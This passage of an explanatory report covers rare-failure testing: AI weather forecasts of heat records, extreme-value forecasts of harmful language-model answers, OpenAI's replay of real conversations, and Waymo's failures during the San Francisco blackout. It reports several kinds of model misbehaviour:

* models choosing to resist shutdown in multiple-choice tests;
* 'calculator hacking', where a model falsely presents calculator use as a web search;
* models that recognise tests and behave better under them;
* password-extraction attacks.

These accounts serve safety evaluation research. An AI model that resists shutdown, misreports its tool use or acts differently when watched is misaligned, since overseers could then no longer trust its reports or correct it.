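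The choice of reference data affects the October studies too. Van Velthoven and colleagues defined the old records from ERA5, so ECMWF's ensemble may have scored worse because its climate differs slightly from ERA5's. When they used ECMWF's operational data as the true values instead, three of the four AI models generally fell behind the ensemble at the old heat record but mostly recovered at more extreme ones. Wessel and colleagues made the opposite switch, from ECMWF's operational data in their main test to ERA5. Against ERA5, the AI models lost their clear lead, and three days ahead they were worse than ECMWF's ensemble at forecasting whether heat records would occur.

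Wessel and colleagues therefore also compared the forecasts with measurements from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 was 10% better than ECMWF's ensemble at forecasting heat records three days ahead, and GenCast was 7% better. At three and a half days, when most of the world's land is in daylight, their leads were 19% and 16%. This is the best evidence that the AI models' lead in forecasting record heat is real, although even the AI ensembles missed about half of the station records entirely.

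### Beyond everything in the training data

The October studies disprove the broad claim that AI models can't forecast beyond local records, but they don't show that the models can extrapolate, because a local record is rarely new to a model trained on the whole world. The United Kingdom first reached 40 °C in July 2022, but the training data contain many days that hot in Spain. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) notes that a local record indicates little about how unfamiliar the event is to a global model. The cyclone study has the same limitation, because its models had trained on strong cyclones.

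The experiment that left strong cyclones out of the training data is still the clearest test of extrapolation, and FourCastNet failed it. The forecaster's dilemma doesn't explain this failure, because models with the same design and the same kind of training forecast the same storms fairly well when their training data included strong cyclones. But FourCastNet gives single-number forecasts, and none of the October studies repeated the experiment with a probabilistic model. Such a model might assign a small but useful probability to a storm stronger than any in its training data, or it might assign no probability to one.

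The answer may also differ between types of weather. Sun and colleagues accept that a model might learn some extremes from weaker examples, even though it couldn't for cyclones. Heat seems a better candidate than wind or rain because temperature varies smoothly over large areas, but no one has shown this by removing all the worst heatwaves from a model's training data. Wessel and colleagues suggest using long climate simulations to test AI models on extremes beyond anything in the historical record.

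## Can the failures that testing did not reach be estimated?

A test with no failures can still show how close the model came to failing, and how much closer it comes as the test grows. The rule of three does not use this information because it counts every pass the same. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this information to forecast failures in a deployment hundreds of times larger than the test. The method relies on extreme value theory, which Bhatia and colleagues also used to generate rainfall maps of a chosen rarity.

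### Fitting a line to the worst scores

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same query may bring 99 refusals and one dangerous answer. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a query brings out a given behaviour its elicitation probability, p. Testers can calculate p from the probabilities the model gives to each word, or estimate it by sending the same query many times. Either way, a query that the model answered safely still provides a number. The forecast then takes four steps:

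1. Convert each query's p into an elicitation score, ψ = −log(−log p), using natural logarithms. A probability of 1% becomes −1.53, 50% becomes 0.37 and 99% becomes 4.60. The scale has no upper or lower limit, so extending it can never give a probability above 100%.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test. For each one, estimate the survival probability S, the share of all queries that score at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, S is 1/1,000 for the highest score and 10/1,000 for the tenth.
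3. Fit a straight line through the ten points, log S = aψ + b.
4. Extend the line. The worst query in n has a survival probability of 1/n, so its forecast score is

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a

To turn the score back into a probability, take p = exp(−exp(−Q)).

Suppose the line has a = −4 and b = −13. For n = 1,000, log n is 6.91 and the score is −(6.91 − 13)/(−4), or −1.52, which corresponds to a probability of about 1%. The table continues the calculation.

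| Number of queries | Forecast score of the worst one | Its chance of producing the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.52 | 1% |
| 10,000 | −0.95 | 8% |
| 100,000 | −0.37 | 23% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.20 | 44% |

A developer who tested 1,000 queries and read one answer to each would probably have seen nothing wrong. But from the same 1,000 queries, the developer could estimate that the worst of a million queries would produce the behaviour almost half the time.

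The line can also answer two other questions. One is how common bad queries are. A probability of 50% corresponds to a score of 0.37, where the line gives log S = −14.5, so about one query in 1.9 million is at least that bad. The other is the chance that the behaviour appears at all when the model answers each of n queries once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The probability that the behaviour appears at least once can be high even if no single query is likely to produce it. If 100,000 queries each have a one-in-100,000 chance of producing it, that probability is 63%.

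The method depends on the tail being straight on this scale, which corresponds to ξ = 0 in the generalised Pareto distribution. Jones and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect a straight tail, based on how language models improve with training, but their main evidence is that a straight line often fits the data.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, tried the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a language model write 100,000 queries about each substance, and put the queries to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku, and the versions of both from before their safety training. They used between 100 and 1,000 of the queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others, and compared the forecasts with the measured values.

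The forecast probability for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when 900 queries were used to forecast the worst of 90,000. The comparison method fitted a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten. The table converts the average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

| Quantity forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, bell curve through all scores |
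|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst query | 47 times | 235 times |
| Share of queries above a danger threshold | 6 times | 4,500 times |
| Chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 times | 330 times |

The bell curve did badly because its shape depends mostly on ordinary queries, which reveal little about the worst ones. It also underestimated the probability for the worst query 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line. Underestimates matter more than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it is.

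A typical error of 47 times may matter little for deciding whether to release a model, because p in this experiment was the chance that the model would produce one exact sentence, which was often tiny. If the true probability is one in a trillion, a forecast that is wrong by a factor of 1,000 does no harm.

A smaller experiment measured something closer to what a developer would want to know. Jones and colleagues sent each query to Claude 3.5 Haiku at least 100 times and counted the answers that contained a key term from the correct instructions. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only about 1.5, compared with about three when assuming that the larger set would contain no worse query than the test. In some cases, the worst query in the test had a below 50% chance of producing such an answer, while the worst in the larger set had an above 50% chance. The forecast predicted this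 in three quarters of those cases.

Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose options such as resisting a shutdown in multiple-choice questions, as its developers varied its standing instructions. The forecast probabilities were off by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points in the harder cases, where no instructions in the test had made the model more than 50% likely to choose such an option. They caution that answers to multiple-choice questions may not reflect what a model does when it can act freely.

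The forecasts can also help a red team decide how to spend its budget. Jones and colleagues considered a team that could buy either many queries from a cheap model or fewer from an expensive one. In 63% of cases, the forecast correctly identified which option would find the worse query, compared with 54% for always making the more common choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

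All of these tests drew the small and large sets from the same source. But after deployment, attackers change their queries when the first ones fail, and customers use new models for new purposes. The larger sets were also small compared with real use, which Jones and colleagues put at billions of queries a day. They expect the linear trend to continue at that scale, but checking it directly would be too expensive.

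### Why the forecast usually errs on the safe side

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, worked out where the errors come from. They split the gap between the forecast score and the actual worst score in the larger set into four parts:

forecast − actual = rank term + curvature term − occupancy term + remainder

The rank term is present even if the tail is perfectly straight. On average, the highest of 1,000 scores is somewhat above the true one-in-1,000 level, while the tenth-highest is close to the true one-in-100 level. A line through the top ten points therefore tends to be too shallow, and scatter among the points makes it shallower still. Scores rise faster with n on a shallower line, so the forecast is too high.

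This overshoot grows as the forecast looks further ahead. With the example's slope of −4, the average forecast score is too high by 0.20 when the larger set is ten times the size of the test, by 0.38 at 100 times and by 0.56 at 1,000 times. In the example, the true figure for the worst query in a million is 44%, but the average forecast from 1,000 tests would correspond to about 67%. Jones and colleagues had noticed the same pattern but did not explain it. Their forecasts were too high more often than too low, and in the red-team experiment the overestimates grew as they forecast further ahead.

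The overshoot is an average, though, so a developer can't treat it as a guaranteed safety margin. About a third of Jones and colleagues' forecasts for the worst query were too low. Even an accurate forecast isn't an upper limit, because Q(n) is the level that one query in n reaches. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that the worst of n queries exceeds it about 63% of the time.

The curvature term depends on how the tail bends. The forecast is too high if high scores become rare faster than the line implies, as they do in a bell curve, and too low if they become rare more slowly. The remainder covers sharper departures from a straight line, such as a hard upper limit on the score. The line continues past such a limit, so the forecast can be far too high.

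To see which of these occur in practice, Schwarzer and Niekum used WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations between people and ChatGPT. From 5,000 conversations, they forecast the highest values in 50,000 for five measures, including the length and toxicity of the reply. On average, the forecasts were too high for four measures and too low for one. Three of the four were probably too high because the values had an upper limit.

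Using more than ten scores doesn't reliably help. With 500, the average forecast for reply length became too low, and for another measure, how improbable each word was according to the model, the average overshoot grew about sixfold. Fitting the line to a larger share of the scores makes it steadier but also includes more of the range where the data curve.

The method is not specific to language models. Schwarzer and Niekum note that the score can be any number that measures how badly a model does. For a model that forecasts electricity demand, it could be how many megawatts the forecast fell below actual demand. The developers would need to check whether the tail of these scores is straight and whether the ten worst cases come from separate events.

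### The kind of failure that the test missed

The occupancy term is the dangerous one because it makes the forecast too low. It arises when a rare kind of scenario causes much worse failures than the rest and the test happens to include no scenarios of that kind.

Suppose that one query in 100,000 uses a trick that reliably defeats the model's safeguards. The chance that 10,000 random test queries include no such query is

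(1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 90%

A million uses will contain about ten of them, and the chance of none is e^(−10), or about one in 22,000. So nine times out of ten, the test misses a failure that is almost certain to happen in use. When it does, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary queries. These scores may lie on a perfect line, and extending the line may correctly give the worst ordinary query in a million a 1% chance of success, but the trick works nearly every time.

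The test doesn't show when this has happened. Two models with the same ordinary scores get the same forecast, even if only one of them has the weakness. For the same reason, developers can't fix the problem by adjusting the next forecast based on how past ones turned out. The adjustment can remove a steady bias, but it adds no information about queries missing from the test.

A somewhat larger test may not help much either. A test of 100,000 queries will contain one query of the rare kind on average, but it could easily contain none or three, and each additional one shifts the line. Schwarzer and Niekum expect forecasts in this range to be erratic. The line describes the rare kind accurately only when the ten highest scores all come from it. That requires well over a million queries, more than the million uses the developers wanted to forecast.

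ERCOT's holiday error during Winter Storm Elliott was a failure of this kind. Even a careful extrapolation from the worst errors the new software made earlier that December would have shown only how the software handled ordinary winter days.

### Training a model to fail predictably

Schwarzer and Niekum's remedy is to change the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. In each step of this extra training, they:

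1. Split a pool of tasks at random into a small set, which stands for the test, and a large one, which stands for use.
2. Fit the line to the ten highest scores in the small set.
3. Compare its forecasts with the highest scores in the large set.
4. Adjust the model to reduce the squared differences, which add up to

L = Σ wⱼ (Qⱼ − Yⱼ)²

Here Yⱼ is the j-th highest score in the large set, Qⱼ is the forecast for it, and the weights wⱼ give equal importance to each tenfold increase in the scale of use.

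The random split has to change at every step. With a fixed split, the model learned to raise its scores on the tasks in the small set, which improved the forecast without changing the shape of the tail.

A worse shortcut is for the model to become predictable by failing everywhere. In one illustrative run, the line gave a forecast of a 35% chance of failure on the worst task before training, when the true figure was 93%. After training, both were about 98%, so the forecast was accurate but the model was slightly more dangerous. For their main experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum therefore blocked any adjustment that would raise the risk on a task. They also penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour or, in the second experiment, for doing its main job worse.

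In the first experiment, the small language model Qwen3-0.6B received a one-word password and an instruction never to reveal it. Most prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract the password. About 0.3% were attacks optimised by computer against this model. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained no optimised attack, while the larger set of 891 contained about three. Schwarzer and Niekum trained the model on 33 passwords and tested it on seven others.

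Training reduced the typical error in the forecast for the worst prompt from a factor of about 57 to a factor of about 1.8. Ordinary safety training, which only lowers the chance of a leak, improved the forecasts much less. It made the model equally safe but changed its behaviour on unrelated conversations over 100 times as much.

The gain in forecasting is less useful than it looks, because both kinds of training cut the chance of a leak on the worst prompt by about 40 orders of magnitude, and nobody needs an accurate forecast at that level. The gain was also much smaller on a model with 8 billion parameters than on one with 0.6 billion. On the larger model, the typical error fell only from a factor of about 12 to about 9, and that experiment used only three training runs.

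In the second experiment, a simulated agent had to cross an eight-by-eight grid to reach a goal. About 0.15% of the layouts were full of traps, and the rest had none. The agent's score was its regret, meaning how far its result fell short of the best possible one.

| | Ordinary training | Training for predictable failures |
|---|---|---|
| Worst regret, compared with before | 1/2.6 | 1/3.5 |
| Squared forecast error, compared with before | 1/15 | 1/14 |
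| The same, after also correcting for steady bias | 1/26 | 1/52 |

The new training alone improved the forecasts no more than ordinary training did. It did better only after Schwarzer and Niekum corrected both sets of forecasts for consistent bias, which suggests that its remaining errors were more consistent.

In both experiments, the training pool contained the rare kind of failure. The final test used new passwords but the same method of attack. The training can therefore make a known rare failure less dangerous and easier to forecast, but there is no evidence that it helps with one the developers have never seen. Schwarzer and Niekum describe their rare failures as synthetic and leave naturally occurring ones to future work.

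### Replaying real conversations

Extrapolation needs test queries that resemble the ones the model will receive. Companies with an earlier model already in use have millions of real ones. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes how the developer of ChatGPT uses them to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. The method, Deployment Simulation, works as follows:

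1. Take a representative sample of recent conversations with the current model, and remove anything that identifies the users.
2. Cut each conversation off after one of the user's messages.
3. Have the new model write the next reply.
4. Use another language model to check the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and search them for new kinds.
5. Take the share of bad replies as the forecast for the new model.
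6. After the release, measure the real rate in the same way and compare.

This is a representative test, like running a new demand model on last winter's days. But a language model's reply affects what the user writes next, whereas a demand forecast hardly affects the next day's weather. OpenAI's simulation stops after one reply. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that simulating several turns didn't noticeably improve the simulation's forecasts in early trials.

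The study covered about 1.3 million conversations with four versions of GPT-5, from August 2025 to March 2026. OpenAI registered forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour by GPT-5.4, ranging from sexual content to lying about tool use. It made forecasts for the earlier versions retrospectively. Half of the forecasts were within a factor of 1.5 of the real rate. If the real rate was 10 in 100,000 replies, such a forecast would be between about 7 and 15.

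The registration was slightly weaker than it sounds, because the final forecasts were filed after GPT-5.4 was released. Williams and colleagues filed their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the release. After it, they improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results.

### Representative against adversarial prompts

Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. They checked how often each method correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. In 13 cases of banned content, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of these cases, and the usual test did so in seven.

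Results on difficult prompts can be misleading about real use. For violent wrongdoing, which means helping with violent crime, the share of difficult prompts that produced a bad reply rose from 1.8% to 4.1% between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but the rate on the mixture of prompts that people actually sent fell from 35 to 20 per 100,000 replies.

The difference between 12 and seven is partly due to how Williams and colleagues counted ties. In three of the 13 cases, all concerning extremism, the difficult prompts produced no bad replies from either model, and each tie counted as a wrong answer for the prompts. In the other ten cases, the simulation was right nine times and the difficult prompts seven times. When Williams and colleagues included types of misbehaviour that the difficult prompts don't cover, the simulation was right about 84% of the larger changes.

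A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as GPT-5.2, was harder to beat. It was closer than the simulation in 9 of the 20 categories, and the simulation was no better overall on the study's main statistical measure. The simulation was closer in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Developers most need to know about those categories, but nobody can tell beforehand which they will be.

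The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, or 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's real rate had been 11, so a forecast of no change from GPT-5.2 would have been much closer.

Williams and colleagues found the main cause of the large errors by having GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the users' messages were the same, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the simulation. For example, some simulated browser tools behaved differently from the real ones. Without such differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because engineers can improve a simulation more easily than they can predict what users will ask.

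Tools are hardest to simulate when a model works as a programming agent, because it may run hundreds of commands that read or change files. Letting an untested model do this on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the results of the commands, and used a third to try to tell the simulated sessions from real ones. At first, the simulated session passed as the real one only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code and a store of past results.

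Outsiders can try a weaker version of the method without access to private conversations. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations from two to three years earlier. Their forecasts were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and were far less accurate for misbehaviour involving tools and long tasks, which are rare in the old conversations.

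### Whether the model recognises the test

A test can also mislead if the model detects it. Language models often write in their reasoning that a task looks like a test, and may then behave better than they would in use. Williams and colleagues measured this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. They asked a separate copy of the model whether each of a set of finished conversations was a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing a safety test, and for any reasoning about who might be checking its work.

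| | Real use | Replayed conversations | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy judged it a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentioned a safety test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–27% (safety tests only) |
| Reasoning considered who was checking | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

The separate copy mostly relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py. Some of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

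Replay largely removes these clues because the messages come from real users. But in this comparison, GPT-5.2 continued conversations in which it had also written the earlier replies. A new model being tested before deployment has to continue conversations in which an older model wrote them. A capable model might notice that those replies don't sound like its own, and the comparison doesn't show whether it would.

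### Why OpenAI still uses adversarial tests

OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. OpenAI presents the method as a complement to red teams and adversarial tests, which can search for rare and severe failures directly. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million, but it would occur about 100 times a day if there were a billion conversations daily.

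Replay can also expose misbehaviour that nobody thought to test for, because its users' messages weren't chosen with any particular failure in mind. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and Williams and colleagues found that an automated search of the simulated replies would have caught it before release. This is a single and rather easy success, since calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only new kind of misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT during the period. The search also relies on reading the model's reasoning, so it would work less well on a model that reasoned less openly.

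Williams and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to extend the method to rarer failures. The extended method would still miss a failure that depends on something only the new model can do, if no user had ever asked the old model to do it.

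## Why can this testing miss the scenarios that matter most?

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at junctions and in traffic lanes. City officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority, stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, one of them at the substation.

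Waymo had prepared its cars for dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and that they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of a large power outage. Sometimes a car also asks a remote employee to confirm its choice. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had few cars, and says they worked well in smaller outages. In the larger outage, so many requests arrived together that a backlog formed, and the cars waiting for answers added to the traffic jams.

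The Voice of San Francisco reported from a city hearing that just over 800 Waymo cars entered the blacked-out area between noon and 11 pm, while the company had about 70 remote assistants. City staff called Waymo's emergency line 31 times and once spent 53 minutes on hold. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software.

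Stalled robotaxis were also a known concern. The state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission (2023), had already asked Waymo and its rival Cruise how often their cars stopped unexpectedly and what remote operators could do about it in an emergency. Waymo doesn't say in its account of the blackout whether it had tested its remote-assistance desk under such a load.

A developer can test for a hazard and still miss the version that causes the damage, for at least six reasons. The blackout involved several of them.

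### What the generator leaves out

A scenario generator varies only the conditions its designers chose to include. If a driving simulator has settings for traffic lights, weather and pedestrians but none for the queue at the remote-assistance desk, it will never reproduce the conditions of the San Francisco blackout.

Reweighting the results can't make up for scenarios that were never tested, because there are no results to weight. A tester who runs a demand model only on icy days learns nothing about its failures on other days. Testing on more icy days would narrow the margin of error, but the estimate would still be wrong.

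Some conditions are included in the test environment but are rare. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) point out in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* that the ten built-in maps of Carla, a widely used driving simulator, contain only two roundabouts, so random routes will seldom include one.

People also leave scenarios out on purpose. *Myth of the AI Oracle* (Brenner, 2026) reports that senior US officers refused in 1941 to run a wargame about an attack on Pearl Harbor because they thought it too improbable. Brenner, a former head of US counterintelligence policy, also warns that synthetic data imitates historical data. Before the Cuban missile crisis, the United States stopped its spy flights over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts wrongly concluded that there were no Soviet offensive missiles on the island, reasoning that the Soviets had never done anything like placing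 them there. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data would tend to make the same error.

A physics simulator can produce a heatwave hotter than any on record, and even a crude scenario generator can combine familiar conditions in ways nobody has seen. But both need the relevant variable to be in the program. Adding a missing variable is often easy once someone notices the gap, which is a good reason to have a red team examine the generator as well as the model.

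### Where the simulator differs from the world

A failure in a simulation may be caused by the simulator rather than the model being tested. Li and colleagues cite an analysis of 192 simulated accidents from one automated search, which found that vehicles other than the one being tested had caused 151 of them. With another method, the other vehicles caused all 1,109 accidents. Developers who retrain on such accidents may teach the car to brake for dangers that hardly exist on real roads.

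Failures that the simulation leaves out are harder to deal with. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people came to San Francisco for the fireworks, and Waymo cars again got stuck in traffic. The company told NBC Palm Springs (2026) that some ran out of battery power while idling. A simulator that models steering and traffic but not battery charge can't reproduce this. Even a simulator that modeled battery charge would probably miss it if each test lasted only a minute or two, as tests of critical situations generally do.

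Testers can filter out false failures by repeating them on real equipment or in a second simulator. To check for signs that the simulator misses real failures, they can run the same ordinary scenarios in simulation and in reality. Dawson and colleagues' small camera-guided car, for example, failed far more often in reality than in simulation. Such a gap suggests that the simulator lacks something, but doesn't show what.

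### The easiest failures to find

A search for failures tends to return to scenarios like the ones that have already produced failures. Li and colleagues describe a tool that produced 330 driving scenarios. Of these, 52 ended in accidents, but only four of the accidents were distinct. The other 48 repeated them with changes to objects that did not affect how the car should drive.

Rewarding a search for finding likely failures helps, but it can still find only what its criterion counts as a failure. For driving software, that criterion is usually a collision. In the San Francisco blackout, cars caused harm by standing still, and a car standing still at a junction scores very well in a test that counts collisions.

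Searches for ever more extreme conditions can also miss moderate disasters that are much more likely. Brown (2025), in *Technology Risk Lessons from the Rise of DeepSeek*, criticizes his own profession, financial risk management, for this. As an example, he says people have thought hard about asteroid impacts that would devastate the whole planet, which have probabilities of 0.001% or less, but much less about impacts that could destroy a city, which have probabilities around 2%. To illustrate with invented figures, a 0.001% chance of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $1 million, while a 2% chance of losing $1 billion is an expected loss of $20 million.

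Testers can reduce the problem by grouping duplicate failures, using several failure criteria, and ranking what they find by probability and harm. Failures that are easy to find still deserve fixing. If the danger comes from an attacker, the easiest failure to find may well be the most important, because the attacker is looking for failures too.

### Passing the hard test and failing the easy one

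Testing at the extremes saves effort only if a model that handles a severe case also handles milder ones. Li and colleagues checked whether this holds for eight openly available autopilots. Four were modular, with separate components for tasks such as perception and planning. The other four were end-to-end AI systems, in which a trained network performs most of these tasks.

The tests covered merging, changing lanes, and crossing junctions with yield signs or traffic lights. In each one, the autopilot had to give way to a vehicle approaching on another road, and a stationary vehicle stood somewhere beyond the point where their paths met. The autopilot could wait or go first. Going first is safe if two conditions hold:

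- **The approaching vehicle is far enough away.** Its distance must be at least T × v, where T is the time the autopilot's car needs to reach the meeting point while accelerating, and v is the approaching vehicle's speed.
- **There is room to stop afterwards.** The distance to the stationary vehicle must be at least the braking distance from the speed the car has reached by then.

Suppose the car needs 3 seconds to reach the meeting point, arrives at 10 metres per second and can stop from that speed in 12 metres. If the other vehicle approaches at 15 metres per second, the hardest case the car can pass by going first has gaps of 45 and 12 metres. Larger gaps make the task easier, since any safe way of driving in the hardest case is also safe with larger gaps. An autopilot that succeeds at 45 metres should therefore succeed at 60.

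Five of the eight autopilots broke this rule, which Li and colleagues call rationality. The table shows how often an autopilot failed a safety test after passing a harder version.

| Autopilot | Design | Share of test cases |
|---|---|---|
| MILE | End-to-end | 7.3% at traffic lights |
| LMDrive | End-to-end | 4.9% when merging |
| Transfuser | End-to-end | 4.2% when merging |
| InterFuser | End-to-end | 3.8% when changing lanes, 1.7% when merging |
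| Apollo | Modular | 3.9% when changing lanes |
| Autoware, Carla, LGSVL | Modular | None found |

The last row is less reassuring than it looks. Autoware never managed to change lanes, and LGSVL failed at traffic lights from every starting position, so there were no successes to compare with in those situations.

Failures were far more common close to the limit, the point where a car should switch from waiting to going. At junctions with yield signs, seven of the autopilots failed in 47.5% to 71.5% of cases near this point, often because they overestimated how quickly their car could get across. A tester who concentrates on hard cases will find these failures, but the ones in the table are rarer and can turn up anywhere among the easier cases. In 12.7% of merging tests, Apollo also made the opposite mistake and waited when it could safely have gone.

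Li and colleagues found a second kind of inconsistency in braking. Apollo needed 26.0 metres more to stop when it started braking at 27.5 metres per second than when it started at 30, and Autoware needed 22.1 metres more. Only LGSVL braked consistently. A car braking from 30 metres per second must pass through 27.5 on its way to a stop, so if it stops in time, one would expect it to do so when it starts at 27.5 from the same place.

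None of the eight accelerated consistently. In one test, the Carla autopilot crossed a junction safely ahead of another vehicle. Li and colleagues then restarted that run from 2.7 metres in, with every vehicle at the same position and speed as before. This time the autopilot accelerated more gently and the two vehicles collided.

These are open autopilots, so the results don't show how often a commercial robotaxi behaves like this. The percentages also depend on how the researchers spaced their test cases. But even one failure in an easier case shows that passing the hardest case doesn't guarantee passing the easier ones.

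Li and colleagues want developers to design autopilots to be consistent from the start, though they find it hard to see how anyone could guarantee this for end-to-end systems. In the meantime, testers can run milder versions of every severe scenario. For a demand model, they would test −12°C as well as −20°C. Comparing the predictions can expose a fault even when nobody knows the correct prediction for either scenario.

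### When everything fails at once

Most tests run one case at a time, so they can't show whether many failures would happen at once. Suppose each of 800 cars stalls on 1% of days. If the stalls are independent, about eight cars stall on a typical day, and the staff can deal with them. If all the stalls have the same cause, all 800 cars may stall on the same day after 99 days without any stalls. Testing a single car would show a 1% stall rate in both situations.

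Shared support staff make this worse, because a queue can appear suddenly. Suppose 70 assistants each need a minute per request. If 800 cars each ask for help every 20 minutes, 40 requests arrive per minute and nobody waits long. If the cars ask every ten minutes, 80 requests arrive per minute and the backlog grows by 600 requests an hour.

The cars can also block one another, as Stanford CIS noted some robotaxis were doing in images of the blackout. Staff may then have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Forecasts can create a similar problem. If neighbouring grid operators all rely on the same weather model, one bad forecast could leave them all short of power on the same night, each hoping to import electricity from the others.

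Developers can test for joint failures. Netflix simulates the loss of a whole region of servers, and Waymo could send its assistance desk a surge of simulated requests without putting any cars on the road. It is harder to know what might fail together. *Chaos Engineering for National Defense* (Judson and Poulin, 2024) mentions that floodwater from Hurricane Sandy disrupted internet services even though the backup generators worked.

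### When the model changes what it predicts

Brenner observes that governments and companies react to one another's moves, whereas rain doesn't stop because someone carries an umbrella. Testing a model on past data relies on the world behaving as it did before the model was in use, so it can miss how others react when someone acts on the model's predictions.

An electricity forecast can change what it predicts if people act on it. Suppose a model forecasts a shortage during extreme cold, and the grid operator asks households to use less power. Demand falls, and the demand forecast looks too high. If the developers retrain on that day's data without recording the appeal, the model may learn that extreme cold lowers demand.

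A model in wide use can also change the conditions it operates in. Waymo said after the blackout that it was adjusting its confirmation checks to match its current scale, because checks that did no harm with a small fleet had helped to jam streets with a large one. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, blamed much of the 4 July disruption on Waymo vehicles in a letter reported in ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). If Lurie is right, the cars were stuck in traffic they had partly caused, which would not have appeared in traffic data recorded before the fleet grew.

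Releasing a model in stages and retesting at each stage catches some of this. It works poorly for effects with a threshold, like the queue above, because everything may look fine until the last increase. Weather models largely avoid the problem because forecasting a storm doesn't change it.

### Does a clean adversarial test do harm?

Critics of adversarial testing worry that a clean result makes people trust a model more than the evidence justifies. A model can pass by luck. Li and colleagues describe a car that merges at constant speed regardless of other traffic. If an approaching vehicle has the same speed, and the danger zone extends 5 metres either side of the merge point, the two can collide only if their distances from that point differ by 10 metres or less. If both distances are picked at random between 0 and 100 metres, the car would pass 81% of the tests.

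A fix can also create confidence that later proves unjustified. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, attributes the incidents to the software either failing to recognise the construction zone or giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving, updated the software, and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

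In November, after Waymo's cars had new encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, California ordered them off its freeways, citing an "imminent hazard" (KTVU, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*, 2026). Waymo then stopped freeway driving throughout the United States (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026). Days later it issued another recall over closed freeway lanes and one over intersections where people direct traffic by hand (Sinkewicz, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*, 2026). The June update hadn't solved the problem of closed lanes, whether because the old fault remained or because a new one had appeared.

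When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable AI model in January 2025, one company's shares lost $593 billion in value in a day. Brown knew of no stress test that had included such an event. The financial risk managers he spoke to had thought seriously about AI, but assumed that only a very large AI event could do much damage outside the industry.

He still defends stress tests. He argues that nobody expects the future to match any one scenario, and that an office that has practised evacuating for a fire is also better prepared for a bomb threat, an earthquake or a toxic spill. The blackout gives this some support. If Waymo's cars hadn't been able to handle dark traffic signals, each of the 7,000 they crossed could have caused another stall.

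Brown's reply seems right that the tests are worth running, since partial knowledge of the tail is useful provided people act on it by fixing faults and practising their response. But the reply is a weak argument for treating a pass as permission to send out more cars. Judson and Poulin suggest that before each experiment, the people who know the system best write down what they expect to happen. If the results keep surprising them, they have good reason to doubt their expectations about conditions they haven't tested.

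### Preparing for events nobody foresaw

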